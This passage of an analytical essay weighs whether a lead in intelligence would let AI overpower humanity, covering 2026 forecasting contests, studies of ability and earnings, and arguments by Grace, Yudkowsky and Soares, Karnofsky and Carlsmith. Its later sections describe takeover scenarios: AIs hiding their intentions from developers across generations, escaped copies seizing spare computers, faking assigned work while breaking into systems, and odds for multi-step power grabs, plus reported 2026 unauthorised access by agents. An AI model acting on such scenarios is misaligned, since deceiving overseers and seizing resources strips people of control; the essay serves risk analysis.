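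Some forecasting error is irreducible, as a small calculation shows. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. Someone who says 70% will have an average error of 0.21, and nobody can do better without more information. Someone who says 60% will have an average error of 0.22, only 0.01 worse than the best possible.

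But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who had seen most of the votes counted could say 99% and be right. AI can raise the limit because it reads so much. The blog post *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) describes a system that interpreted election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The blogger estimates that AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, the company that built the system, so he has an interest in its success.

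#### The 2026 results

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a platform for forecasting competitions, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI could overtake its wider community of forecasters by April and the professionals by mid-2027.

Metaculus then compared the two in a tournament that ran from January to April, with 173 bots forecasting on 297 scored questions. The professionals won again, but their lead had nearly disappeared. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a team of professionals had beaten the team of bots in every comparison up to then. The ten best bots had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, but each score had a confidence interval about 8.5 points wide, so even the best bot was hard to distinguish from the tenth.

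In the seasonal Metaculus Cup, individual people and AI systems compete to forecast the answers to about fifty questions, such as who would win Nepal's election and whether the United States would attack Iran. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and Preseen's AI came third. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in that cup on 5 September, out of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

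Luck affects such a short contest a good deal. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and Preseen's AI had fallen to 40th by then. Telling the Future compares the cups to exhibition matches for this reason. An analysis that the Forecasting Research Institute published in July may be better evidence. It found that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own questions, meaning that their results were statistically indistinguishable.

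These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully *better* than trained people. If people are already close to the limit, they should expect parity. The cups also compared AI with individuals, some of whom use AI for research, and the questions covered more than geopolitics. The comparisons with a team of professionals come closest to the prediction as worded, and the bots had still not won those by spring. The prediction is also somewhat open to interpretation, because Narayanan and Kapoor weren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poorly calibrated probabilities.

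Still, AI has been catching up quickly, and Alexander calls the prediction a great test case. He estimated in summer 2026 that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the top professionals, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would catch up in about six months and be 5 points ahead six months after that. If it levels off at about 36, that will support the idea that people are near the ceiling. He expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

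AI can already earn more than most forecasters could because it can work on more questions. A developer at Preseen used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Alexander attributes such profits partly to speed, because an AI can find and bet on hundreds of mispriced questions a week, while a person may need hours for each. Speed made a large difference here even if the AI's individual forecasts were no better than an expert's, although Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as irrelevant in most areas. But the developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi.

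Most of these tests leave out conditional forecasts, which an agent needs for planning because it has to predict what would happen if it took each possible action. In a later post, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top human forecasters at conditional questions. An AI that predicts elections as well as anyone might therefore still be poor at working out how to change their results.

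### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They included this condition because participants in many persuasion tests have little or nothing to lose. In one study they criticise, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could give a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because people often give to charity of their own accord, such results don't necessarily show whether an AI could talk somebody into doing something dangerous.

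A stronger test would compare AI with people who persuade for a living and measure what listeners do rather than what they say they believe. In such a test, an AI might, for example, persuade three times as many people to donate to a charity as professional canvassers do.

Such a result would count heavily against the view that expert persuaders are close to the limit of what is possible. If canvassers were already persuading nearly as many people as anyone could, no system could do three times as well. But the ratio alone wouldn't show how many people the AI could persuade. If the number of donors rose from one in a hundred to three in a hundred, it would triple, but 97 people would still not donate.

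Measuring donations would also be a weak test of the prediction as worded. Donating costs money, but donors may be glad they gave, and Narayanan and Kapoor have already objected to charity as a measure. A closer test would ask whether AI is better than a skilled con artist at getting people to hand over a password or make a bet they are sure to lose. Researchers could test this with small stakes, but they couldn't ethically let participants come to serious harm, which makes the cases most relevant to AI danger the hardest to test.

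However, an AI might fool many people without being more persuasive than a con artist. A message that fools one person in a thousand would fool a thousand people if it were sent to a million, and an AI could hold a separate conversation with each recipient. Limited patience is one of the minor human weaknesses that Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how to count. Patience could matter more than eloquence to someone looking for the one employee who will let them in.

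## Whether more intelligence brings more power

The fourth premise is that a large lead in intelligence gives a large lead in power. Its defenders usually argue for it by analogy. Humans are like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, so a machine much smarter than humans would decide what happens to us. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post that raises doubts about the analogy, still calls it "pretty compelling" and notes that Yudkowsky used it against François Chollet in 2017.

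Comparisons among other animals give the premise less support. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that elephants do not rule gnats, and do not obviously control their environment more than gnats do. Humans are the one clear case of a species that dominates the rest, so the analogy depends on why humans came to dominate.

### Power from other people's discoveries

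Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a present-day American of average intelligence. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from other continents. Bob's power comes largely from other people's intelligence. Earlier people shared their discoveries, later generations added to them, and banks and instant messaging now let Bob draw on the work of huge numbers of strangers. Grace cites *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, as the standard reference for this view. She writes that human-level intelligence on its own brings almost nothing: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

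In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the writer Magnus Vinding argues that humans gained two abilities that chimpanzees lack: using symbolic language and improving on their ancestors' technology. Each was a step from zero to one, which can't be repeated. Physicists, for example, can make their predictions of the planets' motion slightly more accurate, but they can't invent physics again. Vinding adds that both steps came mainly after the first humans appeared, over thousands of years of cultural change, so better brains alone did not produce them.

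Language can only be invented once, but other steps like it may remain. Genewein and colleagues note that digital minds could copy what one of them has learned directly into the others, which no human can do. Vinding also argues that AI could never be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees, because we can describe any future intelligence with physics, economics and game theory. This is probably true, but understanding an opponent in general terms offers little protection. A chess player who knows exactly how an engine chooses its moves can still lose every game to it.

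Even if culture explains human dominance, brains still matter. No chimpanzee can learn physics, however good the teacher. Some difference between human and chimpanzee minds allowed humans to build a culture, which then multiplied the effect of that difference. The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore still evidence that a difference between minds can lead to dominance, but it is poor evidence that this happens quickly or that one mind could do it alone.

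### Children and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues looked for the difference by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). The children had been talking for about a year but had not yet gone to school or learned to read. The 16 tasks took each child or ape three to five hours in all. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two quantities. The other six concerned other minds, such as learning a solution from a demonstration or following somebody's gaze.

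The children should have led on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, but only on the social tasks if humans have a special ability to learn from one another. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both answered correctly about 68% of the time and orangutans about 59%. Chimpanzees did better than children at using a stick to reach a reward. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the two ape species between 33 and 36%.

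This fits the cultural explanation well, with two reservations. First, the experiment compared small children with much more mature chimpanzees, which were ten years old on average. Adult humans are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this to what children absorb from their culture, but it could also come from general abilities that develop after the age of two and a half. Second, the experimenters were human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks, although the apes had grown up in close contact with people.

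### What machines would inherit

An AI would not start in Alice's position, because developers train it on a large part of what people have written down. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily outdo humans at extracting information from these writings and at coordinating with one another. If she is right, the cultural explanation makes AI look more dangerous, because human power would then come from abilities in which machines may surpass us.

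Some knowledge is harder to inherit because people don't always write it down. They pick up habits and customs by living among others, and a factory's owner benefits from the thinking of everyone who designed it, even if nobody recorded it. Grace expects AI systems could learn this knowledge too if people gave them the same opportunities. An AI system that people kept out of factories, offices and laboratories would have to do without it or work it out again.

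### Ability and success among people

If intelligence brings power, the most intelligent people should tend to have more of it. Grace doubts that they have much more. She cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ, and observes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. The results of larger studies are more mixed.

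#### The top 1%

The strongest evidence that greater ability keeps bringing advantages comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, it plans to follow more than 5,000 talented young people for fifty years. Most of them entered the study in seventh grade, at about age 12, by taking the SAT, a test for students several years older. Nearly all of them would have got full marks on an ordinary test for their age, which would have hidden the differences between them. Those differences may be large, since Wai (2014) writes that a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1%. That roughly matches the bell curve, on which the top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135 and the highest scorer alive would be at about 195.

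*Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that gifted students in long-term studies earned doctorates, patents and university tenure at two to eight times the general rate. Differences in ability seemed to matter even at the highest levels. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* reports that students identified by talent searches earned doctorates at 50 times the general rate. A multiple of 50 is possible only for something that at most 2% of people achieve, so such figures partly reflect how rare the achievement is. Special teaching may also have contributed to the students' success.

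#### Chief executives

Running a company is closer to having power than earning a doctorate or a patent is. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, combined Swedish company records with the results of tests that the army gave to nearly all men at 18. Their data cover 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 became chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, an IQ of about 114, but in the top 0.1% for income. Cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and emotional stability together explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

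Adams and colleagues don't find that returns flatten. Chief executives' scores rose nearly in a straight line with company size and pay, but the relation was weak. For every chief executive of a large company, there were more than 100 managers who had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive but did not become head of a large company in the seven years of data. High ability may be necessary for the job but is far from sufficient.

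American figures look more impressive because they rest on a weaker measure. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* puts about half of the American leaders it covers in the top 1% for ability because they attended universities with very high average test scores. But not every student at such a university is in the top 1%, and attending one also brings useful connections. In Sweden, where the army had tested the men's ability directly, only 17% of the heads of large companies were in the top 4% for ability.

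#### Top earners

In another Swedish study, *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that better-paid men had higher test scores up to a salary of about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The study followed the pay of 59,387 men for 11 years around the age of 40 (Wash Park Prophet, 2023). A University of Amsterdam statement (2023) gives luck and social background as likely explanations.

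Similar data from Finland show the opposite among top earners. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used army tests and earnings for 336,000 men. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged about the 60th percentile for cognitive ability. Those at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged about the 68th for ability, and those in the top percentile about the 80th, so average ability rose faster near the top. Terviö checked whether the Swedish army's coarse nine-point scale could explain the difference from the Swedish results, but using finer scores hardly changed his result, and he called the difference a mystery.

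He and two colleagues then found the same pattern in Norway, in a study of more than 350,000 men in each country. *IQ matters more at the very top* (Cowen, 2024), a blog post, reproduces their abstract. In both countries, the best-paid 1% scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners. The studies therefore disagree about how ability relates to pay among the highest earners, but all find that the best-paid men are only moderately more able than average.

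Great ability can still have a large effect on a person's chances of being among the best paid. Suppose that, of 100,000 men, the ablest 1,000 each have a 10% chance of being among the 1,000 best paid. They would fill about 100 of those places, and the other 99,000 men would fill the remaining 900. An exceptionally able man would then be 11 times as likely as another man to be among the best paid, but nine out of ten of the best-paid men would not be exceptionally able, because exceptionally able men are so few.

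#### Beyond the human range

None of these curves can be extended far above human ability. On the nine-point scale, everyone with an IQ above about 126 gets the same score. Rising curves also have to flatten eventually. Terviö cites a finding that about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. If the share doubled with each further step in ability, it would pass 100% after four steps.

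A flat curve could likewise become steep again. The most capable chief executive has the same 24 hours in a day as any other and can attend only one meeting at a time. A machine that could run a thousand copies of itself would differ from every person in these studies in a way that intelligence tests don't measure.

The first premise also affects how much the human evidence matters. If the human range is narrow, people may be too alike for differences in intelligence to affect their power much, and their example shows little about machines. Grace rejects this defence because she thinks the human range is wide. Those who now accept a wide range have to explain why large differences in ability produce only modest differences in power.

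### Capability and power

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. If that ability includes overcoming opponents and obtaining resources, the fourth premise is nearly true by definition. But the third premise becomes harder to defend, because a machine could not be highly intelligent in this sense without the tools, money and access it needed to achieve its goals. Vinding warns against switching between this broad meaning and the narrower one of good thinking, both in *When Machines Improve Machines* and in a longer critique on the same site.

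Vinding asks what would happen if everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would be no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People could design better machines, but he says that most machines that use or harvest energy already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 40% of that limit could become at most 2.5 times as efficient, and a machine at 15% could become at most about 6.7 times as efficient. People could also build more machines, but that takes energy and materials.

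Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power for a similar reason. People have become powerful by using technology, and they can use AI too, so a dangerous AI should be compared with people who have AI, not people working unaided. Grace makes the same comparison for artists. An AI system that made art would be much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using AI tools in late 2022.

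She also lists reasons why an independent AI might keep an advantage over a person with tools. A tool that does the same job may not exist, and an agent can consider its final goal at every step. It can also use its abilities more smoothly, just as someone who is good at mental arithmetic does sums more often than someone who has to find a calculator. Grace thinks this last advantage matters mainly in short, fast tasks, since someone making a large financial decision has time to get a calculator.

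The comparison between a dangerous AI and humans with AI may be less reassuring in the long run. By 2018, human partners no longer improved an AI's play at Go, so humans working with AI may eventually only approve its suggestions. People would then be safe only if they could trust their own AI systems. Adding more of those systems would not help if they had the same faults as the dangerous one.

### One machine against many people

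A machine more intelligent than any person would still face humanity's combined abilities. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people took several years to build the atomic bomb, even with John von Neumann's help. She argues that if it takes a hundred thousand people to make a new weapon, an entity somewhat smarter than one person should not be able to make a better one by itself.

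Grace's objection is strong against a single machine, but weaker if developers can run many copies. If one AI did the work of ten researchers, 10,000 copies would match a hundred thousand people, as long as they could divide the work as well as people do. Grace accepts this and says the total amount of mental work matters. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems equal to a million modern civilisations probably could. The share of the work that serves the AI's own goals also matters, because little would remain for seizing power if nearly all of it went into jobs people assigned.

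On some tasks, the number of people hardly matters. Grace imagines mathematical problems sorted into levels, where several people can solve problems at level 9 and nobody can solve one at level 10. The first AI to reach level 10 is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it has surpassed all of humanity at that task. Finding a flaw in a well-tested program may sometimes be like this, but building a fleet of ships is not, because it takes a lot of ordinary work.

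Corporations can do things that no individual could, and they pursue goals that differ from ours. Grace points out that much of the argument for AI danger applies to them too. They cause serious problems, but few people expect them to destroy humanity. One could answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate, or that corporations are not intelligent or single-minded enough. Grace replies that the danger then depends on these further differences, which the argument has to include.

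#### Who lets the AI take part

Many people get their power from something others have given them, such as a job, a vote or an audience. A president who loses an election loses most of his power without becoming any less intelligent. Grace notes that an AI may have no right to own property and that its wages would go to its owner. People may also prefer not to give important work to a system whose goals they can't check.

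These barriers last only as long as people are willing to keep them. In one of Grace's scenarios, AI systems have no property or votes, but people can't stop them from speaking, so there is a constant risk that they will talk somebody into handing over power. Even without being persuaded, owners have a reason to give a capable AI more access. A company that lets its AI sign contracts and move money may earn more than a competitor that requires a person to approve each step.

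### When thinking is not what takes the time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are. He meant how much more gets done when intelligence increases and other things, such as experiments, data and institutions, may set the pace. The effect of faster thinking is easy to calculate if the rest of the work stays the same:

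speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the time that goes into thinking, and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, of which researchers spend four on thinking and six on waiting for experiments and permits. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast reduces the four years to a day and a half, but the experiments and permits still take six years, so the whole project is only 1.67 times as fast.

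Better thinking can also shorten the wait for experiments, for example by showing that half of them are unnecessary. Vinding argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon limit progress. He adds that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has slowed slightly. This is a good reason not to assume that more computation brings proportionally more wealth. But for most of that time computers did only part of each job and people did the rest at human speed, so the record may be a poor basis for predicting the effects of machines that can do the whole job.

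Slow experiments would delay an AI that needed a new technology to overpower people, but they would matter much less to one that relied on stolen passwords, bribes or existing weapons. Slow institutions could even help such an AI. If a government needs three weeks to agree on a response and the AI needs three hours to change its plan, the AI can change its plan 168 times before the government acts.

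### Small advantages, many contests

Defenders of the fourth premise can also reply that small advantages in many contests can add up to a large lead in power. Suppose an AI has a 52% chance of winning each of a series of independent contests, such as trades in a market. Its chance of winning more than half of them is about 66% with 101 contests, about 90% with 1,001, and above 99.99% with 10,001.

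This result depends heavily on the contests being independent. For example, the same hidden fact might affect every contest, such as whether the other side's security software has a serious flaw. Suppose the AI has a 62% chance of winning each contest if the flaw exists and a 42% chance if it doesn't, and both cases are equally likely. The AI still has a 52% chance in any one contest. But over 1,001 contests, it will almost certainly win most of them if the flaw exists and lose most of them if it doesn't. Its chance of winning most of them is therefore about 50%, compared with 90% if the contests were independent.

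People may also learn. If they adapt after the first 100 contests and the remaining 901 are even, the AI's chance of winning most of the 1,001 falls to about 55%. Speed could therefore matter as much as skill, since an AI that finished all the contests in an afternoon would leave people no time to adapt.

#### Starting with less

Winning most contests is also not the same as ending up with most of the power. Grace doubts that an agent with more intelligence but fewer resources will necessarily gain on a less intelligent agent with more. A standard problem in probability, the gambler's ruin, shows what the answer depends on. Two players own 100 units of wealth between them and stake one unit on each round until one of them has everything. If a player starts with *i* units and wins each round with a probability of 52%, the chance of getting all 100 is

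(1 − *r*^*i*) / (1 − *r*^100), where *r* = 0.48/0.52

| AI's starting share | Chance of taking everything at even odds | Chance with a 52% chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 30% | 30% | 91% |

A small advantage greatly improves the prospects of an AI that starts with a tenth of the wealth, but one that starts with a hundredth will probably lose everything early, before its advantage can have much effect. It would do better if it could stake less at a time, or return after losing because a copy survived elsewhere.

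Some contests don't allow any losses. If a plan to seize power has ten steps and people would shut the AI down after its first failure, a 52% chance of success at each step gives it about one chance in 700 of completing the plan. Even with a 99% chance at each step, a plan of 100 steps would succeed only 37% of the time. The odds are much better for the AI if it can fail without consequences and needs only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

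Trading, forecasting for money and searching for flaws in software come closest to the conditions in which more intelligence brings more power. An AI can often do them over the internet, repeat them many times and survive many failures. Military coups and national elections are less favourable because they happen rarely, a failed attempt puts everyone on guard, and the AI can usually take part only through people who choose to help it.

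## Which arguments for danger need the gap

Arguments for danger depend on the gap to very different degrees. An AI that had to overpower humanity within a month would need a much larger lead than one that had fifty years, and a very large number of AIs might not need a lead at all. Grace's outline of the standard case starts with AI systems that are "somewhat more capable than the most capable human" and have bad goals, and describes two routes by which they could take control of the future.

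On the rapid route, AI destroys humanity quickly. It might do this by becoming exceptionally intelligent, perhaps through improving itself, or because some highly destructive ideas are only slightly beyond what people can think of. On the gradual route, AI systems accumulate power and resources over time because their greater intelligence helps them do so. Only the argument that AI will become exceptionally intelligent needs a gap nearly as large as the one to the right of Einstein on Yudkowsky's chart.

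Grace thinks rapid destruction is unlikely at first sight, since nothing has ever destroyed the world. This is weak evidence about AI, because nothing like a superhuman AI has existed either. Defenders of the rapid route usually cite recursive self-improvement or the comparison with apes. Grace replies that some feedback loops are slow, such as the long-running one in which technology helps people make better technology. She also doubts that whatever set humans apart from apes is a good guide to the next step.

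### A lead too large to fight

The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, depends on the gap more than the other arguments do. One reason is that it relies on people being unable to foresee how a far more intelligent opponent would attack. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, writes that the book tries to put its readers in the position of Aztecs facing guns. The Aztecs could not have planned a defence against a weapon they did not know existed.

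For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares can't describe the real attack in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that they offer their detailed disaster story only as an example. In the story, an AI named Sable develops its own goals while working on hard mathematical problems, and eventually infects everyone in the world with a virus that gives them twelve kinds of cancer. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticises this story.

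Unfamiliar weapons were only one reason for the Aztecs' defeat. The Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population. The comparison therefore supports the idea that power depends on allies and luck as well as on knowledge.

A large enough gap would also let an AI win even if people saw the attack coming. The forecaster Peter Wildeford's summary of the book, reproduced in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, gives chess and Go as precedents, because programs kept improving at both long after they had passed the best humans. If war, politics and engineering have as much room for improvement beyond human level as chess does, a strong enough AI could beat people at those too. The evidence on forecasting suggests that some important tasks may have much less room.

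The gap matters most to the claim that people could not learn from a failed first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill everyone and resist correction, and a time after. They compare the transition to a rocket launch. Engineers can run simulations and laboratory tests beforehand, but they can change very little once the rocket has left the ground.

### One attempt or many

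Collier's review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, objects that people would have only one attempt if AI changed so abruptly that they could learn nothing about a superintelligence from today's systems. She thinks they will have more than one if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. She also says that the book barely defends the idea that the change will be abrupt, and that AI has already spent much longer between the village idiot and Einstein than Yudkowsky predicted. In response to an earlier version of her essay, Yudkowsky said that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from subhuman to superhuman ability.

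*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book, illustrates this with an asteroid. Suppose astronomers discover one heading for Earth and there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Everything engineers know about spacecraft is relevant, but they still get only one attempt, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. The post also points out that continuous progress can be very fast.

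Collier conceded in a comment under the post that she had overstated the book's assumption, but maintained that the book's story makes sense only with a fairly radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it. She thinks a fast takeoff plays a major role in the story. The defender says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made Sable unable to improve itself much, and that it becomes vastly superintelligent only well after humanity has lost power. If the defender is right, the book's example needs only an AI that is far enough ahead to win, and that lead may be much smaller than the gap on the chart.

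Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, thinks Yudkowsky often conflates two claims about alignment (making an AI's goals the ones people intend). Christiano agrees with the first, that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He disagrees with the second, that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. The asteroid supports only the first claim. It doesn't show how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still apply to an AI that could win.

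*A non-review* argues that we should expect to see failures of growing size long before one that could kill everyone. Skills such as hacking should pass through recognisable stages, with noticeable time between an AI that matches a top security expert of 2025, one that matches a top hacking team and one that matches the most capable state. People will be using AI for defence throughout. And if some of these AIs have bad goals, they would have to hide them perfectly to avoid detection, while still making mistakes in their other work.

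A defender of the book replied in the comments that moving gradually does not remove the problem. At some point failures start to kill the people observing them, and what people learned from earlier failures must still hold then. Another commenter argued that it might not, because an AI with no chance of taking over gains nothing by trying. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what it would do if it were confident of success.

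A third described a case in which studying such AIs would be especially hard. Suppose AIs can reliably hide their intentions once they reach a certain level of capability, but need to be 16 times as capable to take over. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, developers will see four generations whose good behaviour is not evidence of good intentions. Slower progress in this case would give developers more time but not better evidence.

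The same example helps the critics, because all four generations would have to succeed in hiding. If each had a 20% chance of giving itself away, the chance that at least one did would be about 59%. An AI might also attack too early, with only a 10% chance of success, if it expected a more powerful successor with different goals to replace it. A failed attempt would be a warning, although people would still have to act on it.

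#### How sure the conclusion has to be

Defenders of the book accept that present safety research is relevant but consider it insufficient. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, especially since AI systems will be able to help with the research. He regards the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high (for example, 1% to 40%) and favours pursuing many safety measures at once. Another commenter asks in response why anyone should be confident that the research *will* be sufficient.

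Who has to provide the evidence depends on the conclusion. Someone who claims that everyone will almost certainly die has to show that the research will almost certainly fail, but someone who argues only for slowing down just has to show that it might. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* rejects the book's thesis but endorses the weaker claim that it is unclear whether humanity will survive. The gap can make this weaker claim plausible even if nobody can prove that everyone will almost certainly die.

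### Ideas slightly beyond us

Grace's other version of the rapid route needs only a small lead. A mind slightly more able than the best scientist might think of something that lets a single actor do enormous damage. The physicist Leo Szilard had a dangerous idea of this kind in 1933, when he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Most physicists at the time didn't expect anyone to get useful energy from atoms.

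But the first atomic bomb did not explode until 1945, and building it took the Manhattan Project's enormous workforce. If the next destructive idea needs a comparable effort, an AI would have to recruit or deceive many people to carry it out. An idea that a few people could carry out with ordinary equipment would be far more dangerous. Nobody knows whether there is such an idea just beyond what humans can come up with.

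The AI's own goals also matter less in this version of the argument. If a small lead is enough to find the idea, people with slightly weaker AI tools will probably find it soon afterwards, and some of them may want to use it. A safe AI would then reduce the danger only if it helped people defend themselves or kept the idea from those who would misuse it.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could overpower humanity even if it were no more intelligent than people. His 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do remotely from a computer. Developing such a system takes much more computing power than running one copy of it, so its developer would already own enough computers to run a huge number of copies.

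Karnofsky bases his estimate on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used once for training would then be enough for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years of running time. The developer could run around 300 million copies for a year, which is about 6% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion. If the copies worked at human speed without ever stopping, they would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion people who each worked 2,000 hours a year.

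These numbers depend heavily on how much computation training takes. If training took only 10^27 operations and running a copy took as much computation as before, the developer could run about 300,000 copies for a year. That would equal the workforce of a very large company, but it would be too few to overpower humanity. On this argument, human-level AI that arrived early and took little computation to train would therefore start out much less dangerous. Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow quickly in any case, because they could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

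People could try to switch the computers off, so Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need at least one safe headquarters where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. They might recruit people to rent property for them, or break into a company's computers and make it look as if they were still doing their assigned work. He suggests that keeping AIs rare might not prevent this, because if spare computers were plentiful, a single escaped AI could copy itself onto them and would have few competitors.

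In this post, Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AIs want to attack and that they coordinate. He does not argue that they would want to attack. His argument depends heavily on coordination, because a large population is powerful only if most of it is on the same side. A larger population also has more members who could reveal the plan. If each of 300 million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it in a given year, about 300 would.

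Copies of one model are unlikely to act independently, however, so they might all keep quiet or all give themselves away in the same circumstances. Karnofsky expects some AIs to cause trouble early and get caught, but he doubts this would make the world stop using AI. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can quickly go from waiting to fighting once they see a chance of winning together.

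During 2026, AI agents gained access to outside computer systems without authorisation. These incidents show that AI can do harm without being superintelligent, but they don't show that it could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. Breaking into a computer is only one of many steps towards a secure headquarters and an army. The incidents also fit the expectation in *A non-review* that smaller failures would come first, but they don't show that people will learn enough from those failures.

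### A lead at the tasks that bring power

The argument in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* requires AI systems to outperform the best humans, but only at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and military or political strategy. The systems also have to make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people.

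An AI could meet this standard while being far from the optimum and worse than an ordinary person at many other things. The argument still needs some room to outperform the best humans at the tasks in question. If the best human persuaders and strategists are already close to the limit, Carlsmith's systems would have to get their advantage from science and engineering, where experiments often take most of the time. Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. His estimate is far below Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty partly because he multiplies the probabilities of several steps, each of which could fail.

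Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* combines high ability with large numbers. It imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The essay is mainly about the good such a country could do, but the description also works as an argument for danger, because a country with that much talent could be a formidable enemy.

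Each copy of the AI needs to be only modestly smarter than the best individual humans, because the rest of the advantage comes from speed and numbers. A million copies running at ten times human speed could do as much thinking in a year as ten million geniuses. How much power this brings depends on the marginal returns to intelligence, which Amodei himself asks about, since the copies would still need factories and experiments.

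### Losing control without a fight

Grace's gradual route starts with AI systems that are slightly better than people at earning money and gaining influence. If they keep what they gain, their share of both could grow until people no longer control the future, without AI having to win a decisive conflict. Grace can also imagine this happening slowly enough for people to adapt. AI might take several decades to account for most of the world's mental work, and by then people would have long experience of dealing with its attempts to gain power.

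This route doesn't work if the systems' owners keep all the money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even then. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's work and participation. Once AI can supply these, the pressure to serve people weakens.

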